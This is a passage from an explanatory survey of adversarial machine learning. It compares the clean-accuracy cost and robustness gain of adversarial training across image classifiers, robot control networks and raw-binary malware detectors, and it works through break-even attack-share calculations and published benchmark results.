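| MMA, with less emphasis near the boundary | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT, with less emphasis near the boundary | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| GAIRAT, with more emphasis near the boundary | 58.43% | 17.54% |

All three recovered clean accuracy but lost robustness. The scores come from different papers, so small differences between them may not mean much.

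Guidance from an ordinary network has worked better in at least one comparison. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* trains the robust network so that its output on an altered image resembles an ordinary network's output on the clean image. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way had 88.22% clean accuracy and 52.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same architecture trained with TRADES had 84.92% and 53.08%. Guidance recovered 3.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.2 points of robust accuracy, but it required training a second network.

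### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, a developer can combine the outputs of two. If p is the ordinary network's probability for a label and r is the robust network's, a simple mixture gives that label the score

$$(1-w)\,p+w\,r$$

where w is the weight on the robust network. Suppose w is 0.6 and an attacker makes the ordinary network certain of a wrong label. That label starts with a score of 0.4. If the robust network still gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05, the final scores are 0.54 and 0.43, so the mixture is right. In general, it withstands any attack on the ordinary network if the robust network's lead for the correct label is more than (1 − w)/w, or about 0.67 here.

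On a clean image, mixing in the ordinary network's output can correct the robust network's mistake. If the robust network gives 0.60 to a wrong label and 0.35 to the correct one, while the ordinary network gives 0.98 to the correct label, the mixed scores are about 0.60 for the correct label and 0.37 for the wrong one. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

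MixedNUTS (2024) transforms the outputs nonlinearly before mixing them, without retraining the networks. The table compares its RobustBench scores with those of a robust network that has the same architecture as its robust part and is presumably the same network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Images | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
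| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On each set of images, MixedNUTS gained between 1.9 and 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy. But it requires running two networks for every prediction.

A test of a mixture has to attack both networks and the mixing rule together. An attack on only one network may fail because the other can still correct the mixture's answer. The MixedNUTS paper reports that a version of AutoAttack adapted to the method lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.08% to 69.71%. Because the tailored attack made so little difference, the small loss of robustness in the table is fairly credible.

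### Gains that depend on the attack

MeanSparse (2024) shows how a tailored attack can reverse an apparent improvement. It adds a step to an already robust network that removes small variations in the network's internal features. Clean accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points. These are the robust accuracies on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, standard AutoAttack | With it, tailored attack |
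|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under standard AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to make all three networks more robust. An attack tailored to MeanSparse used a smooth approximation of its added step to compute gradients. Under this attack, all three networks were less robust than they had been without MeanSparse.

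Some methods change the meaning of the network's outputs, which creates a different problem for a standard attack. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a dummy class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The network should mostly classify clean images of cats as "cat" and altered ones as "dummy cat". A separate step then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" in the final prediction. This is meant to free the network from having to treat clean and altered images as the same thing. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy when the method is added to four common training methods.

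A tailored test has to attack the final label, after any dummy class has been converted to its real class. For example, a network might give an image 0.50 for "cat", 0.10 for "dummy cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "dummy dog". An attack that only lowers the "cat" output might move 0.45 of it to "dummy cat", which improves the attack's objective but leaves the final answer as "cat". A suitable attack lowers both cat outputs until one of the dog outputs is highest.

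An adaptive adversary knows about the conversion and can include it in the attack, although the developers argue that keeping the conversion outside the network makes a real attacker's task harder. The test should also include alterations unlike those used in training, because the dummy classes encourage the network to recognise altered images. The developers found that separating clean and altered images completely made the network overfit to particular attacks, so they split each training label between the real class and its dummy. The reported gains are convincing only to the extent that the attacks covered both weaknesses.

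### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues based a training method called RAAT on their finding about images near the decision boundary. It perturbs those images less and adds a penalty to the loss. For the penalty, RAAT makes two variations of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The penalty applies when the network's output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked variations.

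They compared RAAT with ordinary PGD training on the same networks, averaging three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and images | PGD training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |

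The improvements are small, and the gain in clean accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 network is well within the variation between runs. None of these networks was trained on extra images, which is one reason their scores are far below the top scores on RobustBench.

The main results use PGD, AutoAttack and another standard attack, none of them designed for RAAT. RAAT adds nothing to the network at prediction time, so an attack doesn't need to account for any extra step, but training alone can still mask gradients. On the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, RAAT was 3.2 points better than PGD training under 100 steps of PGD but only 1.2 points better under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack could reduce the difference further.

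Wang and colleagues also compared a version of RAAT (2026), built on ReBAT, with other recent methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18. It reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack. ReBAT itself (2023) had 82.09% and 50.72%. RPAT (2025) had almost the same results, 82.27% and 50.75%, but the comparison includes no attack designed for RPAT. PGD training with the network's weights averaged over the course of training had 83.50% and 49.89% on the same architecture. Compared with this simpler method, the RAAT version was 1.8 points higher in robustness and 0.7 points lower in clean accuracy.

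## When is a loss of clean accuracy worth accepting?

Better training has reduced but not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy, so anyone deploying a robust model still has to decide whether to accept what remains. That decision depends largely on the attack share, the fraction of inputs that an adversary has altered. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) point out that most papers on attacks and defences assume an attack share of either 0% or 100%, and they derive a rule for the shares in between.

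### Overall accuracy and the break-even attack share

If r is the attack share, C a model's clean accuracy and R its accuracy under attack, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,C+r\,R$$

Switching from an ordinary model to a robust one lowers C by some amount L, the clean loss, and raises R by some amount G, the robust gain. The switch costs (1 − r)L on ordinary inputs and gains rG on attacked ones. These are equal at the break-even attack share:

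$$r^{*}=\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Below r\*, the ordinary model gets more inputs right overall, and above it the robust model does.

Training with PGD lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. The loss L is therefore 7.9 points and the gain G is 42.3 points, so the break-even share is 7.9/50.2, or about 16%.

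| Attack share | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.3% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| 20% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| 40% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Samsinger and colleagues use the same network and clean accuracies as above but put the break-even share at about 17%, where two lines cross on their graph. They don't state which accuracies under attack they used. The published PGD results give a break-even share of 15.7% for the 20-step attack and 14.7% for the seven-step attack. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because at an attack share of 17% the two networks differ by only 0.6 points.

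A stronger attack could change the break-even share. If it reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 40% and the ordinary network's to zero, the break-even share would be 16.5%. The share cannot be lower than 14.7% at this budget, because the true robust gain is at most 45.8 points.

The break-even share of attacked inputs varies widely among newer models. It is 26% for the ImageNet ResNet-50 networks on RobustBench, which lose 12.5 points of clean accuracy and gain 35.0 points of robust accuracy. It is 1.5% for the leading CIFAR-10 model, which has only 1.1 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard and 73.7 points more robust accuracy. Compared with a larger ordinary model with nearly 100% clean accuracy and no robustness, the CIFAR-10 model's break-even share would be about 8%.

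### Choosing how much robustness to buy

A developer can also choose between robust models of different strengths. Each increase in strength has its own break-even share, which follows from the clean accuracy it costs and the robustness it adds. The TRADES networks of Zhang and colleagues, for example, have a weight β that sets how much training favours robustness. Comparing neighbouring values of β gives these ranges:

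| Attack share | Best of the five networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18.5% | β = 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 18.5% to 22% | β = 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 22% to 39% | β = 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 39% to 68% | β = 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| Above 68% | β = 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The network with the highest robust accuracy is worth choosing only if an adversary has altered more than two thirds of the inputs.

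Some models are not the best choice at any attack share. Samsinger and colleagues examined four versions of another adversarial training method. An ordinary network was best below an attack share of about 10%, one version between 10% and 30%, and a stronger version above 30%. The remaining two were never best. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a similar comparison, in which the defence adversarial logit pairing overtook the ordinary model at an attack share of 7.1%. A PGD-trained model in the same comparison had higher clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model and was more robust than the ordinary one, but at every attack share one of the other two did better overall. The 7.1% figure comes from a ten-step attack, so it may be too low.

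### Errors that do not cost the same

The rule so far treats every error as equally costly. Samsinger and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and acknowledge that it is open to question. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

$$r^{*}=\frac{L}{L+kG}$$

If a successful attack does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary error (k = 10), the PGD-trained network breaks even when 7.9/430.9, or about 2%, of inputs are attacked. That value of k might suit a system that controls access to a building, where an ordinary error delays an employee and a successful attack lets in a thief.

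The relative harm of different errors can also favour the ordinary model. Gilmer and colleagues note that a spam filter does more harm by discarding an important email than by letting spam through. The spammer alters only the spam, so the more harmful errors are on ordinary inputs. If losing an important email is ten times as bad as letting spam through, k is 0.1, and the same accuracy figures give a break-even share of 65%. Those figures come from photographs, so this example shows only how strongly the relative harm of errors affects the result.

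The robust model may also cost more to run. If a correct answer is worth v more than a wrong one, and the robust model costs an extra c per prediction, Samsinger and colleagues' formula amounts to adding c/v to the clean loss in the numerator. If c is 1% of v, the break-even share of the PGD-trained network rises from 15.7% to 17.7%. Adversarial training usually doesn't change the cost of running a given architecture, so running costs matter mostly for defences that process each input several times or combine two networks. The extra cost of training, divided by the number of predictions the model will make, can be added to c.

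### How a fixed-attack test changes the decision

Testing with the wrong attack can make a useless defence seem worth the clean accuracy it loses. FGSM training lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network by 4.9 points and raised its accuracy under FGSM from 32.7% to 95.1%. These figures give a break-even share of 4.9/67.3, or about 7%, which is less than half the share for PGD training. A developer who tested only with FGSM would therefore choose FGSM training over PGD training.

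Under 20 steps of PGD, the robust gain is −3.5 points, so no attack share justifies FGSM training.

Real attackers may be a mixture. Suppose that a fraction q of the attacked inputs come from adversaries who adapt and use PGD, while the rest come from attackers who keep using FGSM. If G₁ is the robust gain under FGSM and G₂ the gain under PGD, the defence pays as long as

$$r\big[(1-q)\,G_1+q\,G_2\big]>(1-r)\,L$$

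This calculation only combines the published accuracies, and neither Mądry and colleagues nor Samsinger and colleagues make it. At r = 20%, FGSM training adds 12.5 points to overall accuracy through the attacked inputs if nobody adapts, and subtracts 3.9 points through the ordinary ones. Each additional percentage point of adaptive attackers reduces the gain by about 0.13 points, so the defence no longer improves overall accuracy once q reaches about 65%. The next table adds the PGD-trained network at the same attack share.

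| Attacked inputs from adaptive adversaries | Ordinary | FGSM-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7% | 91.3% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| 65% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| 100% | 76.9% | 72.2% | 79.0% |

The PGD-trained network has higher overall accuracy than the FGSM-trained one once q exceeds about 60%, slightly before FGSM training stops being better than no defence. Its overall accuracy varies by two points across the whole range of q, compared with 19 for the FGSM-trained network. At a lower attack share, FGSM training stops being better than no defence at a lower q, about 28% when r = 10%.

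The value of q may well rise after release. Attackers who find that FGSM no longer works have a reason to try other attacks, and one person can publish a working attack for others to use. An estimate of q based on attacks on the old, undefended model is therefore likely to be too low.

Even the 95.1% figure is for an unusual attacker, who has the defended network's weights but uses them for only a single gradient step. When the FGSM examples were computed on a separate ordinary network, accuracy was 53.7% after FGSM training and 21.3% after ordinary training, so the break-even share is about 13%.

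### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that research on small perturbations addresses real security problems. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people could not notice, and found no convincing example. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers also want the stream to stay up and will tolerate obvious changes. Malware authors have no reason to start from a randomly chosen program and alter it only slightly.

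They also argue that lower clean accuracy is a security weakness. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. In Mądry and colleagues' results, this works on 4.8% of images with the ordinary network and 12.7% with the PGD-trained one, so an attacker would need on average about 21 attempts against the ordinary network and eight against the PGD-trained one. In the overall-accuracy formula, these attackers' inputs belong with the ordinary inputs, because the robust model does worse on them.

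The case for robust training is weaker still when attackers make changes outside the training budget. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit easy to read. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. If half of all attackers use such methods, and the robust model does no better against them than the ordinary one, the gain from robust training halves and the break-even share for the CIFAR-10 network rises from 16% to 27%.

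Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM reaches only a tiny set of points around an image, but for most undefended models those points almost always include an error, so an attacker can cause errors on demand instead of waiting for a lucky input. Goodfellow considered it too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is, and he recommended approximating the conditions the model will actually face.

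Research on real attacks mostly suggests that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that academic work often studies a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders normally cannot obtain a network intrusion detector's gradients or send it queries, and that many calculated changes are impossible to carry out because the detector's input features depend on one another. The paper considers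 most defences against gradient attacks too burdensome for what they achieve in this setting.

An attacker can adapt without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone attacking a malware detector could make random changes to a file and keep whichever version works best, otherwise following the same procedure as a gradient attack. This attacker would still be adaptive, so evidence that attackers seldom compute gradients is weaker evidence about q, the fraction who adapt, than it first appears. Also, few attackers will bother with sophisticated methods while simple ones still work, so a defence that stops the simple ones would give them more reason to use sophisticated ones.

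The argument for worst-case testing is that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, as Athalye and colleagues hold. This argument does not assume that most attackers are experts. A worst-case test measures R, the model's accuracy under the strongest available attack, while evidence about real attackers helps to estimate r and q, so the two sides are partly arguing about different terms in the same formula. A developer can accept that gradient attacks are rare and still need the worst-case figure to know what would happen if they became common. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to the epsilon ball is harder to answer this way, because it concerns whether R measures the right kind of attack.

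### Whether secrecy helps

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether a defender gains by not revealing if a model is robustly trained. They used nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Their attacker cannot see or query the target and has to build the attack on a substitute model. They consider this the most realistic case because companies usually keep their weights secret and can limit the number of queries.

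Attacks worked best when the substitute was of the same kind as the target. These are the error rates on ImageNet for one of the strongest attacks:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker knows that the target is defended, a defended substitute raises the error rate to 36.41%. If the attacker has to guess whether it is defended, the defender does best by using an ordinary model about 22% of the time, which limits the error rate to 36.07%. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points in this case. In the cases where secrecy helped, the average reduction was 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the reduction was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

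These gains are very small compared with the effect of the defence itself. Fenaux and colleagues also assume that an adversary has altered every input, so their calculation ignores clean accuracy. Their tables can still be used to estimate the share of inputs this kind of attacker must alter before the defended models make fewer errors overall than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended models had 6.3 points less clean accuracy on average, and the best attack on each kind of model caused errors on 98.4% of images for the ordinary models and 29.5% for the defended ones. The break-even share is therefore about 8%. On ImageNet it is about 11%.

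Keeping the weights secret can strengthen the case for robust training, because attacks built on a substitute model still defeat ordinary models almost completely on CIFAR-10. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, PGD examples from a separately trained copy left the ordinary network with 0.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained network with 64.2%. The break-even share of attacked inputs therefore falls from about 16% to 11% when the attacker has only a copy.

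### Attackers who weigh their own costs

Samsinger and colleagues also ask when a rational attacker would bother to attack. Suppose that each attempt costs O, a success earns W, a failure brings a penalty F, and the attack succeeds with probability S. The expected profit per attempt is −O − F(1 − S) + WS, which is positive if

$$S>\frac{O+F}{W+F}$$

If an attempt costs 1, a success earns 100 and failures go unpunished, attacking is profitable whenever the success rate is above 1%. The 20-step PGD attack succeeds on 96.5% of inputs with the ordinary network and 54.2% with the PGD-trained one, so a rational attacker would attack either. Samsinger and colleagues think attacking is usually profitable, because computing an attack costs little and few attackers face punishment. The attacker then alters every input they control, so r equals the share of inputs they control. The researchers expect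 this share to be low in practice, possibly only 1%, so the defender may do better with the ordinary network even though the attacker always attacks.

If the attacker's penalty for each failure rises to 200, the threshold becomes 201/300, or 67%, and only the ordinary network is still profitable to attack. A defender who visibly commits to the PGD-trained network would then face no attacks and keep its clean accuracy of 87.3%. The ordinary network's accuracy falls below that once the attacker controls more than 8.6% of inputs, so deterrence nearly halves the break-even share.

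There is no such commitment in the game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, because both sides choose at the same time. If the costs are the same and the attacker controls enough inputs, both sides would have to randomise. The defender would use the ordinary network about 30% of the time. The attacker would alter 15.7% of inputs, the break-even share, because any other share would give the defender a clear best choice. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this balance would occur in practice, because a small change by either side upsets it.

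Their conclusion that rational attackers nearly always attack also depends on treating the initial costs, such as studying the target, obtaining data and training a substitute model, as already paid. An attacker who has not yet paid them will start only if the expected profit over all the inputs within reach covers them. This may explain why gradient attacks can be rare even when each attempt is profitable.

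### When the attack share is unknown

Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice neither side knows how many inputs the adversary can influence. A precise estimate is often unnecessary. If the break-even share is 16%, the ordinary network is the better choice for a developer who is confident that the attack share is between 1% and 10%, and the PGD-trained network is better if the range is 20% to 40%.

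If the plausible range for r includes the break-even share, the choice depends on how the developer weighs risk. Suppose r could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The PGD-trained network is 5.4 points less accurate overall than the ordinary one if r is 5%, and 12.2 points more accurate if r is 40%. A developer who wants to limit the largest possible loss would therefore choose the PGD-trained network. Maximising average accuracy requires only the expected value of r, because overall accuracy is linear in r.

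An average can hide rare but severe attacks. If nobody attacks for eleven months and an adversary then alters half of all inputs for a month, the average attack share is about 4%. Over the year, the ordinary network is more accurate, at 91.4% compared with 85.6% for the PGD-trained network. During the month of attacks, however, its accuracy is 49%, while the PGD-trained network's would be 67%. An operator who had both networks ready and switched as soon as the attack began would average 92.8%, but an adversary could exploit this by attacking briefly and leaving the operator with the less accurate network after the attack ended.

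Records of past attacks give only partial information about the attackers. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what they know about the model, what they can change and what they want. It proves that, for linear models, an observed attack cannot identify all three, because whatever two of them are, some choice of the third can explain the attack. A defender may therefore be unable to tell whether an attacker knew the model or had different aims, which makes q hard to estimate from logs. Defences built on an inferred attacker still achieved about 90% to 100% of the robustness improvement possible with full knowledge of the real one. However, Choi and colleagues tested only simple models and assumed that the defender knew the general form of the attacker, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

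### Alternatives to retraining

Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs to protect attacked ones. An operator can sometimes get protection with less loss of accuracy by changing the system around the model, for example by adding human review. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposed attack on traffic cameras in which a driver alters a licence plate so that the software misreads it. Because people can check the photographs and a wrongly fined driver can go to court, an attack that fools only the software achieves little.

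Suppose an ordinary network has a filter that sends 50% of attacked inputs and 2% of unattacked ones to reviewers who always answer correctly. If 5% of inputs are attacked, the reviewers see about 4.4% of all inputs and overall accuracy is 93.1%, compared with 85.2% for the PGD-trained network without review. If attackers learn to avoid the filter completely, accuracy falls to 90.7%, which is still higher than the PGD-trained network's. If 40% of inputs are attacked, the same failure would make the ordinary network far less accurate than the PGD-trained one, so the filter needs its own test against an adaptive adversary. Reviewers also cost money and make mistakes, and a system that must respond within a fraction of a second cannot wait for them.

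Limiting queries makes it harder for an attacker to search by trial and error. For example, a social media site might ban an account after its first attempt to upload a prohibited image. The random-line attack on MNIST succeeded after a median of six queries, so a generous limit would not stop it. A limit, like the query-monitoring defence of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, also does nothing against an attack prepared elsewhere, so it works better as an addition to robust training than as a replacement.

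As a third approach, Samsinger and colleagues suggest making attacks less profitable by raising the cost of each attempt, reducing the reward for success or increasing the penalty for failure. These measures need not affect clean accuracy, but they work only on attackers who respond to incentives.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some developers also have legal duties under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use, and providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not prescribe adversarial training, so providers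 still have to justify the balance they choose. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

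## What has robust training cost and gained in particular applications?

The break-even share compares individual wrong answers, but many systems make a long series of decisions, and users care whether the whole task succeeds. Robust training has reduced robots' performance more than their accuracy figures suggested, while some malware detectors have lost fairly little accuracy. In image classification, most of the accuracy loss occurs in a few classes. For language models, researchers have measured the gain in robustness much better than the loss in performance.

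### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at about one metre. One network recognises the hand gestures that turn this behaviour on and off. A second network uses laser scanner data to pick one of seven movements. The researchers ran several versions of each network through seven scenarios, such as parking in a garage or driving down a narrow hallway. No attacker took part, so the runs measured only the drawbacks of robust training.

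The gesture network learned from 1,825 images. Its robust versions trained on FGSM examples with a budget of one or two brightness levels:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Misread gestures in the seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 level | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 levels | 71.9% | 18 |

The last column counts only mistakes that switched the robot on or off, which may be why losing 5.6 points of accuracy at the smaller budget made no visible difference. At the larger budget, the robot misread gestures in all seven scenarios, and the network gained very little protection. Even on its training images, it was only 32.5% accurate under attack, no better than guessing among three gestures.

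The laser network needed stricter protection, because a wrong movement could drive the robot into a person. Lechner and colleagues defined a set of laser scans in which something is less than 20 cm in front of the robot, then trained the network until they could prove with a certified method that no scan in the set produced a forward movement. At safety level 1, at least three neighbouring rays have to detect the obstacle, while at level 2 one ray is enough. Level 3 also covers scans in which the other rays reach further.

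| Safety level | Clean accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attacker who altered the laser readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. The certified networks were immune to this attack but much worse at navigating.

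A loss of eight points was enough to make the robot fail two scenarios because its errors were clustered. At levels 1 and 2, every failure happened while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations in which training had forbidden forward movement. The other two certified networks also failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed. Suppose a robot gets stuck after five wrong movements in a row. If it chooses wrongly 23.2% of the time and its errors fall at random, the probability that five given movements are all wrong is about 0.07%. With the same overall accuracy, its errors could instead cluster so that it chooses wrongly 80% of the time near obstacles, where the probability would be 33%.

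Lechner and colleagues also prove that the network's average loss is at least as high outside the protected set as inside it. The proof assumes that training pushes every loss inside the set below a threshold while the average training loss stays above that threshold, so the conclusion follows almost directly. The robot's failures are better evidence, although seven scenarios are a small sample.

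### Newer training methods for robots

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 networks to see whether better training methods had changed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training.

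In the first task, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the curve of the road from camera images. Each network trained only on summer and winter images, then drove 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most of the networks trained without attacks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash, while no network trained with a large attack budget drove safely. The larger network and the vision transformer coped best with heavy adversarial training, but no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night.

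These runs also had no attacker. They were harder than a test on recorded images because a steering mistake changes what the camera sees next. Small errors can therefore build up until the car leaves the road.

The results for gesture recognition were more encouraging. Lechner and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 459 new images they collected to resemble real use of the robot. They measured accuracy under attack on the original validation images, using a multi-step version of FGSM that changed each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

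| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4 levels | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8 levels | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8 levels, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

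Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy here only because the two columns use different images.

The network in the last row is 5.2 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network and 88.9 points more accurate under attack, so its break-even attack share is about 5.5%. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network of the same architecture, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Lechner and colleagues conclude from all three tasks that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness. For this network, that holds only if attacks are fairly rare or the attack used in the test was too weak. It may well have been too weak, because nobody tailored it to these networks.

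The third task was laser navigation with certified safety. Making the network 16 times larger raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5% at safety level 2 and from 51.8% to 53.9% at level 3. Earlier trials on the physical robot suggested that it needs more than 80% accuracy, which no certified network reached.

### Malware detection

Malware detectors usually scan far more harmless files than malicious ones, so researchers commonly fix the false-alarm rate before measuring how much malware the detector catches. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* with MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. They used 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, the ordinary network caught 96.1% of unaltered malware.

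Lucas and colleagues used three published attacks, Disp, IPR and Kreuk, that alter a program's bytes but keep the malware working. They trained networks with versions of these attacks that took little compute, then ran much longer versions against each trained network with full knowledge of its weights. The adversary re-optimised every file for the network under test but did not invent a new method. The attack success rates come from 100 malicious programs, with each attack repeated five times.

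| Training | Unaltered malware caught | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| On Disp | 94.8% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| On IPR | 95.4% | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| On Kreuk | 90.1% | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| On all three | 91.2% | 14% | 13% | 21% |

The Disp and IPR rows are averages over four networks trained with different settings.

Training on one attack protected well against that attack and unevenly against the others. Training on Disp reduced IPR's success almost as much as training on IPR did, but training on IPR barely reduced the success of Disp or Kreuk. The network trained on all three attacks resisted Kreuk better than the one trained on Kreuk alone. Lucas and colleagues also tested the network trained on all three against another team's collection of alterations, which was not used in its training. It recognised 49% of the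 altered files, compared with 23% for the ordinary network.

These figures are a reasonable argument for robust training. The network trained on all three attacks catches 4.9 percentage points less of the unaltered malware than the ordinary network, but stops 76 points more of the Disp attacks. It therefore catches more malware overall if attackers use Disp on more than about 6% of malicious files. For IPR, which seldom fooled the ordinary network, that share must exceed 27%.

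With the false-alarm rate still at 0.1%, the network trained on all three attacks would miss about 880 of 10,000 unaltered malicious files, compared with 390 for the ordinary one. An operator could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this would also cause more false alarms. If, for example, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, one million harmless files a day would produce 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. If each alarm took an analyst five minutes to check, the extra 4,000 would add about 333 hours of work a day.

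Training on stronger attacks could backfire. When Lucas and colleagues allowed the Kreuk attack to add more bytes during training, the network caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. The network distinguished malware from harmless files so poorly that an attacker had to do little to get under the alarm threshold.

Two other defences did worse. Training on random alterations of the same kinds reduced Disp's success rate only to 78% and gave no protection against IPR. An older defence, which hides a random quarter of each program's code from the network, reduced Disp's success rate from 86% to 65% but lowered the share of unaltered malware caught from 96% to 56%.

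Training also took considerable computation. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through the training data with the original IPR attack would take 31 years if they generated the examples one at a time. They shortened the attacks, fixed inefficient code and ran more than 140 processes in parallel, which cut a pass to between one and ten days. A faster method, Greedy, doesn't require altered programs to still work. Training with it reduced Disp's success only to 67%, and the network caught 86% of unaltered malware. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a later paper on reducing this computation, also describes Greedy training as faster but far less effective.

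### Classes that lose more than the average

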